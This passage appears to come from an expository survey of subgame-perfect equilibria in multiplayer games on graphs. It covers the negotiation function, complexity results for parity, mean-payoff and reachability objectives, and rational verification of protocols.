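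When the deletions stop, if a player i can force a win from a state, i wins every play from that state that uses only the remaining moves. If i cannot force a win there, the coalition of the other players can make i lose using only the remaining moves. In the equilibrium, all players follow the remaining moves, and if one deviates, the others switch to the coalition strategy against that player.

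No deviation helps. Suppose that player i deviates after some history. If i could force a win at that point, i would have won without deviating. Otherwise, the coalition strategy makes i lose. Player i cannot escape by using a deleted move, because the procedure deletes i's moves only at states from which i can force a win, and the coalition strategy never lets the play reach such a state.

The threats are credible because the punishers also use only the remaining moves, so a punisher who can force a win never gives it up to punish another player.

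A strategy machine for this equilibrium needs to store only the previous state and the last player to deviate, if any. With k players and n states, (k + 1)·n memory states are enough, so a game with three players and five states needs at most 20. With two players no memory is necessary, because it is an SPE for each player always to use the punishing strategy against the other.

### A mean-payoff game without an SPE

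Mean-payoff games always have a Nash equilibrium, but some have no SPE. Brice credits this result to a 2003 paper by Solan and Vieille. The standard example is the game, described in the discussion of weak SPEs, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass.

It can be written as a mean-payoff game with four states, a, b, c and d. Player 1 moves at a, and can pass to b or end the game by moving to c. Player 2 moves at b, and can pass back to a or end the game by moving to d. Passing gives player 1 a reward of 0 and player 2 a reward of 2. Staying at c gives them 1 and 0, and staying at d gives them 2 and 1. The moves into c and d happen at most once, so their rewards do not affect the mean payoffs.

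There are four stationary profiles, and each one fails:

| Player 1 at a | Player 2 at b | Payoffs from a | Profitable deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| passes | passes | (0, 2) | Player 1 ends the game and gets 1 |
| ends | passes | (1, 0) | After a history that ends in b, player 2 ends the game and gets 1 instead of 0 |
| ends | ends | (1, 0) | Player 1 passes and gets 2 |
| passes | ends | (2, 1) | Player 2 passes forever and gets 2 |

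Making the deviation in one row leads to the profile in the next row, and the last row leads back to the first.

Strategies with memory do not help either. Suppose that some profile is an SPE.

1. The players cannot both pass forever after any history. Player 1 would get 0, and could get 1 by ending the game at the next visit to a.
2. Player 1 cannot end the game after any history. If player 1 passed instead, someone would end the game later, by step 1. If that were player 2, player 1 would get 2 instead of 1 by passing. If it were player 1, player 2 would get 0 and could get 1 by ending the game at b straight away.
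3. Player 1 therefore passes after every history, and player 2 must end the game at some point. This gives player 2 a payoff of 1, but passing forever would give 2.

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games*, give a similar argument with different numbers but the same ranking of outcomes for each player.

The game does have Nash equilibria. For example, player 1 can pass on the first visit to a and plan to end the game on any later visit, while player 2 always ends the game. Player 1 then gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. Player 2 has no reason to pass, because player 1 would then end the game and player 2 would get 0. But this threat is not credible, because player 1 would get 1 by carrying it out and 2 by passing again.

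When a mean-payoff game does have SPEs, some may need infinite memory. Brice and colleagues describe a two-state game in which the players punish a deviation by delaying the agreed play until the deviator's average reward has fallen far enough. Each delay is finite, so it does not change the punisher's long-run average, but a player who keeps deviating suffers one delay after another. The delays have to grow, because a few bad rewards hardly change the average over a long history. A machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot count ever-longer delays.

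### Equilibria up to a small gain

If a game has no SPE, we can look for a profile that comes close. For a number ε ≥ 0, an ε-SPE is a profile in which no deviation after any history gains more than ε:

μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ | h) ≤ μᵢ(σ | h) + ε.

A 0-SPE is an ordinary SPE. In the example above, every profitable deviation in the argument gains at least 1, so the game has no pure ε-SPE for any ε below 1. It has one for ε = 1, in which player 1 always passes and player 2 always ends the game. Brice reports that every mean-payoff game similarly has a least ε for which an ε-SPE exists. This least ε scales with the rewards, so multiplying all the rewards in the example by 100 would raise it from 1 to 100.

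According to Brice and colleagues, Flesch and others proved in 2010 that games with lower-semicontinuous payoffs, which may drop in the limit but not jump up, have an ε-SPE for every positive ε. Mean-payoffs are not lower-semicontinuous.

Randomised strategies can do better. Suppose player 2 always ends the game, and player 1 ends it with probability 0.01 at each visit to a and otherwise passes. If player 2 always passed instead, player 1 would eventually end the game and player 2 would get 0, so player 2 has no reason to deviate. Player 1 gets 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99 on average and could get 2 by always passing. This profile is therefore a randomised 0.01-SPE, and a smaller probability gives a smaller ε. Flesch, Kuipers, Schoenmakers and Vrieze conjectured that every mean-payoff game has randomised ε-SPEs, and Brice lists the conjecture as open.

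### Strategy profiles as infinite trees

Every parity game has an SPE, so the remaining problem for these games is constrained existence, which means deciding whether some SPE meets a given constraint, such as players 1 and 3 winning. Ummels's 2006 paper also gave the first algorithm for this problem, using tree automata.

The starting point is to write a strategy profile as an infinite tree. The tree has one node for each history, and the children of a node are the histories one move longer. Each node is labelled with the move the profile prescribes there, so every profile corresponds to one labelled tree.

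A tree automaton reads such a tree from the root down. At each node, it reads the label and sends copies of itself to some of the children, where they continue independently. It accepts the tree if every copy meets an acceptance condition along its branch. An alternating automaton may also choose between several ways of continuing.

To recognise SPEs, the automaton can test the Nash condition at every node for every player i. At least one of two statements must be true:

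- If everyone follows the labels from this node, player i wins. One copy follows the labelled moves and checks that the least of i's numbers to recur forever is even.
- Player i loses whatever i does, as long as the others follow the labels. Copies follow every branch that i could produce and check that the least recurring number is odd on each.

If the first statement is true, player i has nothing to gain, and if the second is true, i cannot win by deviating. If neither is true, i loses by complying but can win by deviating. In the signing example, suppose the label after Adélaïde has signed prescribes that Barthélémy refuse. He loses by following it and wins by signing, so the automaton rejects the tree.

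Another copy of the automaton follows the labelled play from the root and checks the payoff constraints. The automaton then accepts exactly the trees that represent SPEs with acceptable payoffs, so the algorithm only has to test whether it accepts any tree. If it does, it accepts one that a finite machine can generate, so the designer also gets machines that implement the strategies.

The automaton needs only polynomially many states, but the usual way to test whether it accepts anything is to convert it to an automaton without alternation, which can be exponentially larger. The algorithm therefore takes exponential time. The best lower bound known at the time was NP-hardness, and later work closed the gap by proving the problem NP-complete.

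This method does not work for mean-payoff games, because a finite automaton can track which numbers keep recurring but not an average that depends on every reward so far.

### Reaching a target as quickly as possible

Brihaye and colleagues proved in 2015 that quantitative reachability games, where players want to reach their targets quickly, always have a finite-memory SPE, and that constrained existence is decidable for them. Their algorithm starts with all plays and repeatedly removes those that some player would want to leave. It uses logical formulas to describe the infinite sets that remain.

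Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2019), in *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games*, replaced these sets with numbers. The label on a state is the greatest number of moves that the player who controls the state will accept to reach the target from there. A play respects the labels if, from every state it visits, the player who controls that state reaches the target within the number of moves on its label.

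Labels start at 0 on a player's own targets and at infinity everywhere else, so every play respects them at first. Bruyère, in *Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Reachability Games*, gives the update rule. For a state v that player i controls and that is not a target of i,

new label of v = 1 + min over next states w of (the most moves i needs from w on any play that respects the current labels).

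In other words, player i picks the next state with the best guarantee, assuming that everyone will accept only what the current labels allow.

For example, suppose two processes each want to deliver a message quickly, and process 2 moves first, at state p.

| State | Process | First option | Second option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 2 | join process 1 at q | a slow route that delivers only message 2, after 4 moves |
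| q | 1 | ask process 2 to share, which leads to r | a slow route that delivers only message 1, after 3 moves |
| r | 2 | accept, which delivers both messages in 1 move | refuse, after which neither message ever arrives |

The labels change as follows.

| | p | q | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| First update | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second update | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Third update | 3 | 2 | 1 |

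In the first update, process 2 can deliver its message from r in one move by accepting. At q, process 1 cannot yet rule out a refusal, so the best it can guarantee is 3 moves, by taking the slow route. At p, process 2 cannot rule out that process 1 will take the slow route and leave message 2 undelivered, so the best it can guarantee is 4.

The label 1 at r now excludes a refusal, so in the second update process 1 is guaranteed delivery within 2 moves if it asks to share. This excludes its slow route, which takes 3 moves. In the third update, process 2 is therefore guaranteed delivery within 3 moves if it joins process 1. A fourth update changes nothing.

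Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues prove that a play respects the final labels if and only if it is the outcome of an SPE. In this example, only one such play starts from p. Process 2 joins, process 1 asks to share, and process 2 accepts. In a Nash equilibrium, process 2 may instead take its slow route because process 1 threatens to take its own slow route if process 2 joins. The second update rules out this threat as not credible, since process 1 would deliver its message sooner by asking to share.

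In general, the right label for a state also depends on which players have already reached their targets, because those players no longer care what happens. The algorithm therefore uses an extended graph whose states also record the set of players who have reached their targets. With k players there are up to 2^k such sets, each corresponding to a region of the graph. Players never leave the set, so a play passes through at most k + 1 regions.

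The algorithm starts with the region that comes last, updates its labels until they stop changing, and then works backwards one region at a time. The proof that constrained existence is in PSPACE relies on this order. The problem is also PSPACE-hard. The corresponding problem for Nash equilibria is only NP-complete, both in this setting and for ordinary reachability. Bruyère reports that the SPE problem is PSPACE-complete for ordinary reachability too.

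### Equilibria that leave several moves open

An ordinary strategy prescribes exactly one move after each history, which is a problem if that move is unavailable. Goeminne and Monmege (2025), in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*, therefore use multi-strategies, which give a player a non-empty set of allowed moves after every history. A profile of multi-strategies is a permissive SPE if every ordinary profile that stays within it is an SPE. The previous section described how to check this condition for a given machine, whereas here the task is to decide whether suitable multi-strategies exist.

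A game may have no permissive SPE that allows the most moves. For example, after a collision in the channel game, every finite limit on jamming gives a permissive SPE, but removing the limit does not.

Goeminne and Monmege instead measure permissiveness by penalties. Whenever a play visits a state, the player who controls it incurs a penalty for each move that their multi-strategy excludes there. The penalty for a move is 1 unless the designer gives it another weight. Whatever limit the protocol sets on jamming, process 1 incurs a total penalty of at most 1, at the point where the protocol finally excludes jamming. Only a protocol with no limit would avoid any penalty, so the lowest possible penalty for a permissive SPE is 1.

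A player's main penalty is the highest total on any play in which everyone complies, and the retaliation penalty is the highest total after someone has deviated. In one of Goeminne and Monmege's examples, a permissive Nash equilibrium has main penalties of 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. It is not a permissive SPE, because player 2 plans to lose at a state that compliant plays never reach, although a winning move is available there. In a permissive SPE of the same game, player 2's main penalty is 11 for excluding two moves, one of weight 10, that could lead to a loss from that state.

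An algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether there is a permissive SPE that keeps each penalty within a given upper bound. It can also handle the added condition that chosen players win on at least one compliant play, or on all of them. The proof shows that if a solution exists, so does a tree-shaped certificate whose height is polynomial in the size of the game and the largest penalty bound. The result therefore assumes that the bounds are written in unary, so that a bound of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols instead of four digits.

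## Computing equilibrium outcomes with the negotiation function

The algorithms in the previous section use tree automata for parity objectives and integer labels on states for players who want to reach a target quickly, but neither method works for mean-payoff games. In 2021, Brice and colleagues generalized the labelling idea with the negotiation function, which identifies the SPE outcomes in a large class of turn-based games on finite graphs, including parity and mean-payoff games.

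### Requirements and rational punishments

A requirement λ labels each state v with a value λ(v), the least payoff that the player who controls v will accept from there. The player accepts any payoff if λ(v) = −∞ and none if λ(v) = +∞. A play is λ-consistent if, at every state v it visits, the player who controls v gets at least λ(v) from the rest of the play.

A requirement λ also limits how players can punish one another. When the other players punish player i, their strategies are λ-rational if, after every history compatible with those strategies, player i can continue in some way that makes the rest of the play λ-consistent. The punishers can therefore always expect acceptable payoffs if player i stops deviating, but they may end up with less if player i never stops.

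The negotiation function takes a requirement λ and returns a new one. For a state v that player i controls,

nego(λ)(v) = inf over λ-rational σ₋ᵢ of sup over σᵢ of μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ),

where all strategies start from v. The formula has three parts:

- μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ) is player i's payoff when the others play σ₋ᵢ and player i plays σᵢ.
- The supremum over σᵢ is the best that player i can do against σ₋ᵢ.
- The infimum over σ₋ᵢ means that the others pick the punishment that hurts player i most, but only from the λ-rational ones.

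The new label of v is the payoff that player i can secure from v when the other players respect the current labels. If they have no λ-rational punishment, the new label is +∞ by convention. Labels never decrease, because player i can always continue in the way that makes the play λ-consistent, which gives a payoff of at least λ(v).

### The three-state example

Brice illustrates the function with a game with three states, a, b and c. At a, player 1 can stay or move to b. At b, player 2 can stay or move to c, where the play remains forever. Both players get 1 if the play reaches c and 0 otherwise. We start from the requirement λ₀, which every play satisfies, and apply the negotiation function repeatedly.

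| Requirement | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ₀ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| λ₁ = nego(λ₀) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| λ₂ = nego(λ₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ₃ = nego(λ₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first step allows every punishment. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by staying at b forever, so the label of a becomes 0. At b, player 2 can secure 1 by moving to c.

In the second step, any λ₁-rational strategy for player 2 must eventually move from b to c instead of staying at b forever, because b has label 1. Player 1 can therefore secure 1 by moving to b. The third step changes nothing, since no payoff is higher than 1.

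Staying at a forever is consistent with λ₁ but not with λ₂. It is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium in which player 2 makes a non-credible threat to stay at b. A play that goes through b to c is consistent with both requirements and is the outcome of an SPE.

### Why fixed points give the equilibria

The example follows a general theorem of Brice and colleagues, which requires prefix-independent payoffs and "steady negotiation". Steady negotiation means that whenever there is a λ-rational punishment against a player, there is a harshest one, so the infimum in the formula is a minimum. This holds automatically when players can only win or lose, because there are only two possible payoffs. It also holds in mean-payoff games, but that takes a proof.

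Under these conditions:

- A play is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with λ₁.
- A play is the outcome of an SPE exactly when it is consistent with some fixed point of the negotiation function, which is a requirement λ with nego(λ) = λ.

The Nash case restates a known result in new notation. The label λ₁(v) is what a player can secure from v against a coalition of all the others, and in a Nash equilibrium the others can threaten to punish any deviation by forming this coalition.

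Suppose first that σ is an SPE. Let λ(v) be the infimum of the payoffs that σ gives player i, who controls v, over all histories that end in v. After any history, the play that σ prescribes is then λ-consistent, so σ punishes every deviation in a λ-rational way. If nego(λ)(v) were higher than λ(v), player i could secure more than λ(v) against these punishments after any history that ends in v. But after some of those histories, σ gives player i λ(v) or a payoff arbitrarily close to it. Player i would then have a profitable deviation, which is impossible in an SPE. Hence λ is a fixed point of nego. This half of the proof does not need steady negotiation.

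For the converse, take a fixed point λ and a λ-consistent play. The players follow this play until someone deviates. If player i deviates at v, the others switch to the harshest λ-rational punishment from v. This limits player i's payoff to nego(λ)(v), which equals λ(v) because λ is a fixed point. Player i would have received at least λ(v) without deviating. If a punisher deviates, the other players punish that player in the same way. Punishers have no reason to deviate, because the play planned after every history is λ-consistent.

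Player i may deviate again during the punishment, from a state where the other players can now limit player i to a lower payoff. The other players then switch to the harsher punishment. Each switch lowers the limit, which can take only finitely many values because there are finitely many states, so the players eventually settle on one punishment.

The negotiation function never returns lower values for higher inputs, so by Tarski's theorem it has a least fixed point, λ\*. Lower labels allow more plays, so the λ\*-consistent plays are exactly the SPE outcomes. The requirement that labels every state +∞ is also always a fixed point, but no play is consistent with it.

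### What happens when there is no SPE

The labels of the ending game from the earlier sections show why it has no SPE. Player 1 moves at a and player 2 at b. The payoffs are (1, 0) if player 1 ends the game, (2, 1) if player 2 does, and (0, 2) if both pass forever. The table omits the two final states, where neither player has a choice.

| Requirement | a | b | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
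| λ₁ | 1 | 1 | Each player can secure 1 by ending the game |
| λ₂ | 2 | 1 | Player 2 must end the game eventually, so player 1 passes |
| λ₃ | 2 | 2 | Player 1 never ends the game, so player 2 can pass forever |
| λ₄ | +∞ | +∞ | No play satisfies both labels |

In the last step, player 2 gets 2 only if both players pass forever, which gives player 1 nothing. No play from either state is λ₃-consistent, so no SPE exists.

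Brice and colleagues extend the theorem to ε-SPEs by using requirements that the negotiation function raises by at most ε at any state. In the ending game, the function raises the labels (2, 1) to (2, 2), so (2, 1) meets this condition for ε = 1. This fits the earlier finding that the game has a pure ε-SPE for ε = 1 but not for any smaller ε.

### Computing one step

The formula for the negotiation function ranges over infinitely many strategies, so it does not tell us directly how to calculate a label. János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski had already found a way to describe the calculation as a game in 2017, in *A Characterization of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Plays in Borel Games of Perfect Information*. In the version that Brice and colleagues use, the game is between Prover, who represents the punishers, and Challenger, who represents player i:

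1. Prover proposes a λ-consistent play from the current state.
2. Challenger accepts it, or picks a state on it that player i controls and makes a different move there.
3. After a deviation, Prover proposes a new λ-consistent play from the state that the deviation led to.

Challenger receives player i's payoff from the resulting play, and Prover tries to keep it low. Unlike in the Prover game for SPEs in the section on simultaneous moves, only one player ever deviates, and the labels stay fixed. The payoff Challenger can secure is nego(λ)(v).

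For example, in the ending game with the labels λ₂, starting from b, player 1 now insists on 2, so Prover can only propose plays in which player 2 ends the game. Whenever the proposed play reaches that point, Challenger can make player 2 pass instead. If Challenger always does this, both players pass forever and player 2 gets 2, which is the label λ₃(b).

Flesch and Predtetchinski designed their procedure to prove that equilibria exist rather than to compute them. It labels histories instead of states, and each round may involve solving infinitely many infinite games. If there are finitely many possible payoffs, the procedure gives exactly the SPE outcomes. For games with infinitely many possible payoffs, such as mean-payoff games, they proved only that it keeps every SPE outcome and that every outcome it keeps is an ε-SPE outcome for every ε > 0. According to Brice, the 2021 work characterized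 the SPE outcomes exactly for games with steady negotiation.

Brice and colleagues get an algorithm by letting Prover propose one move at a time. The game then has to record which states the play has visited since the last deviation, because Prover must satisfy all their labels. If Challenger stops deviating and the rest of the play is not λ-consistent, Challenger's payoff is +∞. With n states in the original game, Prover has up to n·2ⁿ positions, or 10,240 for n = 10.

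In mean-payoff games, Challenger has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position. There are finitely many such strategies, so an algorithm can try them all and compute Prover's best reply to each. The same argument shows that mean-payoff games have steady negotiation.

### Why repeating the step may never end

In a parity game, each label is 0 or 1 and never decreases. If we start with every label at 0, each round before the last changes at least one label to 1, so a game with n states needs at most n changes.

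In a mean-payoff game, the labels can keep rising forever. Brice and colleagues give an example in which player 1 controls state a and player 2 controls state b. They can alternate between a and b forever, for a payoff of 2 each. Either can instead leave for a region where a third player, who always gets 0, makes all the choices. If player 2 leaves, the third player can choose any x between 0 and 1, giving 2 − x to player 1 and 2 − 2x to player 2. If player 1 leaves, these payoffs are swapped.

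At first, player 1 can secure only 1, because player 2 might leave and the third player might choose x = 1. By symmetry, the label of b is 1 too. But now player 2 will accept leaving only if 2 − 2x is at least 1, so x is at most 1/2 and player 1 can secure 3/2. In the next round player 2 also insists on 3/2, so x is at most 1/4 and player 1 can secure 7/4. After n rounds both labels are

2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹,

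which gets ever closer to 2 without reaching it.

We can find the limit without running the iteration by solving for a fixed point of the negotiation function. Each new label is 1 plus half the old one, so a fixed point t satisfies t = 1 + t/2, which gives t = 2. Brice and colleagues show that in every mean-payoff game the function is piecewise affine, meaning it has finitely many pieces, each given by a linear formula like this one. Their algorithm writes out all the pieces and solves for the least fixed point. It gave the first proof that the constrained existence problem for SPEs in mean-payoff games is decidable, but it takes doubly exponential time.

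### Guessing a fixed point instead

By the theorem, a play is an SPE outcome if it is consistent with some fixed point, so an algorithm does not have to find the least one. It can guess a requirement and a play, then check that the requirement is a fixed point and that the play is consistent with it and meets the payoff constraints. If the guesses have polynomial size and can be checked in polynomial time, the constrained existence problem is in NP.

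Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2021), in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games*, used this idea to close the gap between the NP lower bound and the exponential-time upper bound for parity games. Checking a fixed point reduces to confirming, at each state labelled 0, that the player cannot force a win against λ-rational opponents. The algorithm does this by guessing a winning strategy for Prover in the game above.

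Such a strategy can be short. All that matters about a proposed play is which states it visits, the order in which they first appear, and which states recur forever. Prover can therefore propose the same play every time the game restarts from a given state. Each play can consist of an initial segment of at most n³ + n² states followed by a loop of at most n² states.

To check the guess, the algorithm builds a graph with one node for each proposed play. It adds an edge from one play to another if player i can deviate from the first and cause Prover to propose the second. Prover's strategy fails exactly when player i can either reach a proposed play that player i wins or win by deviating forever. Ordinary graph search can check for both cases in polynomial time.

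The constrained existence problem for SPEs in parity games is therefore NP-complete. Brice reports in his thesis that this holds even for co-Büchi objectives. The method also scales better with the number of players than Meunier's Prover game. Brice and colleagues point out that the size of the Prover game is proportional to the number of possible payoff combinations. With 20 players who can each win or lose, there are over a million such combinations.

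Finding the least fixed point is harder than finding some fixed point. Brice and colleagues show that checking whether a requirement is a fixed point is NP-complete, while checking whether it is the least one combines an NP problem with a coNP problem. Ummels's deletion procedure from the previous section produces a fixed point, but it may not be the least one. When a player has several winning moves, the procedure keeps only one, which can give other players guarantees they do not have. In one Büchi game, the resulting labels rule out a play that is the outcome of an SPE.

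### Short certificates for mean-payoff games

The same approach is more difficult for mean-payoff games, because labels can be any real numbers and a play may not settle into a loop. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022), in *The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games*, nevertheless found certificates of polynomial size. A certificate has three parts:

- **A requirement.** The fixed points form a finite union of regions bounded by linear inequalities. There may be very many inequalities, but each has short coefficients. The least fixed point is a corner of one of the regions, so its labels are fractions with polynomially many digits.
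- **A description of a consistent play.** It lists the states that the play visits, the states that recur forever, and the proportions in which the play mixes the loops between them.
- **A proof that the requirement is a fixed point.** This uses a third, more compact version of the game between Prover and Challenger.

The description of the play needs a separate set of proportions for each player because the mean-payoff is defined as a limit inferior. Suppose one loop gives rewards (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If a play alternates between them in stretches, each far longer than everything before it, each player's average comes close to 0 again and again. Both players therefore get 0, a payoff that no single mixture of the two loops has.

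Brice and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-hard by encoding a logical formula as a game. A player called Solver cycles through the formula's clauses forever, picking one literal from each. Every variable x has its own player, who gets 0 for one move each time Solver picks x and 1 for every other move. When Solver picks "not x", player x may end the game and then get 1 forever, while Solver gets 0. If Solver regularly picked both x and "not x", player x would average less than 1 and so would end the game. Solver can therefore get 1 in an SPE only by picking literals that do not contradict one another, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

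The constrained existence problem is therefore NP-complete here too, whereas the upper bound a year earlier was doubly exponential. Brice and colleagues show that even without payoff constraints, deciding whether a mean-payoff game has an SPE is NP-hard. A certificate proves that a suitable equilibrium exists, but it may not give a designer a program, since some of these equilibria need infinite memory.

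### The weak negotiation function

Brice later introduced a simpler function that does the same job for weak SPEs. As explained earlier, a profile is a weak SPE exactly when no player gains by changing a single move after any history. The new function therefore has to consider only one deviation at a time. For a state v that player i controls,

wnego(λ)(v) = max over moves from v to w of inf over λ-consistent plays π from w of μᵢ(vπ).

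In words, player i chooses the next state, and the players then follow whichever λ-consistent play from that state is worst for player i. Player i does not deviate again, so the definition needs neither rational punishments nor a game between Prover and Challenger.

In the three-state example, the ordinary and weak negotiation functions give the same labels. In the ending game, both change the labels from (1, 1) to (2, 1), but the weak function stops there. With these labels, player 2 ends the game in every consistent play from a. If player 2 passes once, the continuation still gives player 2 only 1, so the label of b stays at 1. The ordinary function raises it to 2 because it also counts the deviation of passing forever. The weak function's fixed point (2, 1) gives the weak SPE outcomes found earlier.

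Brice proves that a play is the outcome of a weak SPE exactly when it is consistent with a fixed point of the weak negotiation function. The conditions are less restrictive than for SPEs because a history may affect payoffs, as it does with discounted rewards, as long as it never changes which of two continuations a player prefers. The game must also satisfy a version of steady negotiation, as mean-payoff games do.

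It follows that the constrained existence problem for weak SPEs in mean-payoff games is NP-complete. The certificate again contains a requirement λ and a λ-consistent play, but checking it is much simpler. For each move from a state v to a state w, the algorithm guesses a λ-consistent play from w that gives the player who controls v at most λ(v). This shows that the weak function raises no label. The function may lower some labels, so λ may not be a fixed point, but its labels are at least as high as those of the least fixed point, and any λ-consistent play is therefore a weak SPE outcome.

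### A shorter existence proof and an open conjecture

Brice also uses the weak function to give a new proof that every mean-payoff game has a weak SPE. It is much shorter than the proof by Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues described earlier.

The new proof applies the weak function repeatedly, starting from λ₀. In each round it chooses a "best successor" for every state, meaning a next state that guarantees the most, under the current labels, to the player making the move. It keeps the earlier choice as long as that choice is still among the best. The main step is to show that following the best successors from any state always gives a play consistent with the current labels. Each round therefore has a consistent play from every state, so no label can become +∞. The labels converge to the least fixed point, which must also have a consistent play from every state, and that play is the outcome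 of a weak SPE.

The ending game shows why players must keep their earlier choice when there is a tie. Under λ₁, player 1's best successor is to pass and player 2's is to end the game. Under λ₂, passing and ending are equally good for player 2, since both guarantee 1. If player 2 switched to passing, following the best successors would make both players pass forever, and player 1 would get 0, which is below the label 2.

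Brice suggests that a similar argument could settle the conjecture from the previous section that every mean-payoff game has randomised ε-SPEs. In the known examples, such as the ending game, a player only needs to take some action with a very small probability to punish anyone who deviates forever. A new variant of the negotiation function might capture such punishment, and a proof like the one for weak SPEs might then show that its labels stay finite.

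Nobody has yet defined such a variant, and adding small probabilities to an arbitrary weak SPE would not be enough. For example, in the weak SPE where the solar plant stands idle forever, no other player can punish the plant, with any probability, for producing forever instead. The new function would have to rule out such equilibria, which the weak negotiation function accepts.

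## Testing whether every equilibrium meets a specification

The algorithms in the previous section search for one SPE with acceptable payoffs. A verifier can use the same search to look for an SPE with unacceptable payoffs. If the search finds none, every SPE of the system meets the specification.

This test suits a system in which every component is free to choose its strategy. In the other form of rational verification, one component already has a fixed program. The channel game is an example in which the two forms give different results.

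### The verdict for the channel game

Let the specification be that both messages arrive. Every SPE of the channel game meets it, because each process can secure a payoff of 1 and only plays that reach b give both processes that payoff. The Nash equilibrium in which process 1 threatens to jam violates it. So the system passes if "rational" means SPE but fails if it means Nash equilibrium. A verification report for a multi-agent system therefore has to name the equilibrium concept, or its verdict has no definite meaning. The Nash test is more cautious because every SPE is a Nash equilibrium, so a system that passes the Nash test also passes the SPE test.

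Now suppose that process 1 has a fixed program and only process 2 responds.

| Program of process 1 | Rational responses of process 2 | Do both messages arrive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| send at s, resolve at c | send | yes |
| send at s, jam at c | send or wait | no |
| always wait at s, resolve at c | send at some point | no, only message 2 |

Two of the three programs fail, although every SPE of the original game meets the specification. A fixed program is not necessarily a rational choice for process 1, so the result about SPEs does not apply to it.

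When only one process responds to the program, Nash equilibrium and SPE give the same verdict. Process 2 then faces a one-player problem, and any play that is best for it from the start remains best at every later point. We can extend such a play to a subgame-perfect response by adding a best continuation after every other history. The verdicts can differ once two components respond, because the components can threaten each other.

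### Building the program into the game

*Rational Verification for Nash and Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) defines a Leader-fixed SPE as a profile in which no player other than Leader gains by deviating after any history that Leader's fixed strategy permits. Leader's incentives do not matter. Her payoff is used only to express the specification, which is met when the payoff exceeds a threshold t. In the channel game, we can give Leader a payoff of 1 at b and 0 elsewhere, and set t = 0.

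The program comes as a strategy machine, which may leave some choices open, as a protocol does. The question is then whether every strategy that the machine permits meets the specification. Brice and colleagues turn this into a question about all equilibria of a larger turn-based game, the product game:

1. Each state combines a state of the original game with a memory state of the machine.
2. Leader controls nothing. Wherever the machine leaves a choice open, a new player called Demon makes it.
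3. Demon's payoff is always 0.
4. The other players have the same moves and payoffs as before.

Demon has no reason to prefer one choice to another, so any strategy of his can be part of an equilibrium, including the one that is worst for the specification.

For example, suppose process 1 always sends at s and its machine allows both jamming and resolving at c. Only process 2 now has a choice at s, so the game is turn-based. The product game has an SPE in which Demon always jams and process 2 waits, so message 2 never arrives and the protocol fails. If process 1 itself chose at c, it would resolve in every SPE, and the test would miss the fault. If the machine allows at most two rounds of jamming, Demon must eventually resolve. Process 2 then gets 1 by sending and 0 by waiting, so every SPE leads to b and the protocol passes.

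A protocol can pass even if it permits some harmful behaviour. One of Brice's examples works like a client deciding when to connect to a server, which plays the role of Leader. Both get a long-run average of 1 if the server serves the client forever, and 0 if the client never connects or the server drops it. The machine lets the server drop the client only if the client has spent an even number of steps outside. The client can guarantee itself 1 by connecting after one step, so it gets 1 in every equilibrium, and so does the server.

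The product game is not much larger than its parts. With 10 game states and 5 memory states, it has at most 10·5 + 10·5² = 300 states. The reduction in the other direction is also easy. To ask whether player i gets more than t in every equilibrium of a game, we add a Leader who controls nothing and receives player i's payoff. The two questions are therefore equally hard for most objectives.

### What the test costs

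Deciding whether every SPE meets a specification is the complement of a constrained existence problem with a single bound, so the earlier results carry over. Brice and colleagues cover five kinds of objective.

| Objective | Does every subgame-perfect response meet the specification? |
| --- | --- |
| Parity | coNP-complete |
| Mean-payoff | coNP-complete |
| Quantitative reachability | PSPACE-complete |
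| Discounted sum | at least as hard as an open problem |
| Energy | undecidable |

For parity and mean-payoff objectives, the short certificate for a "no" answer describes an SPE that violates the specification, in the form that the negotiation function provides. The same problems for Nash equilibria are also coNP-complete, so ruling out non-credible threats does not move them to a harder class. For parity objectives, Brice also gives an algorithm that scales well with the number of states when there are few players and few distinct numbers on the states.

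With energy objectives, checking a given strategy machine is coNP-complete, but no algorithm can decide whether every SPE meets a specification, even if only two players respond to Leader. The proof uses two-counter machines, which can carry out any computation with two whole-number counters, and a player's store of energy can represent a counter. In the Nash version, a search will eventually find a violation if there is one. It is not known whether such a search exists for SPEs, because some payoffs are available only in SPEs with infinite memory.

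The open problem behind the discounted-sum result is the target discounted-sum problem, which asks whether a sequence of two possible rewards can add up to exactly t. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 2/5, so that we want

r₀ + (2/5)r₁ + (2/5)²r₂ + … = t.

Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, the discount factor is 2/5, and the discounted sum must equal a target t. The rewards after the first contribute at most 2/3. The first reward must therefore be 1 if t is at least 1, and 0 if t is at most 2/3. If t lies strictly between 2/3 and 1, there is no solution. To find the next reward, we subtract the first from t, multiply by 5/2, and apply the same test to the result. Starting from t = 6/5, we get about 0.787 after 13 steps, which is between 2/3 and 1, so no sequence of rewards adds up to 6/5. Nobody knows a method that decides, for every discount factor, whether a given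 target has a solution.

The equilibria of a game can depend on whether such an exact sum is possible. Suppose two players receive opposite rewards, and the first can leave for a payoff of t and the second for −t. If both stay, a third player, who always gets 0, picks the rewards. Both stay in some SPE only if the rewards can add up to exactly t. To verify that somebody leaves in every SPE, we would have to show that the rewards cannot add up to t.

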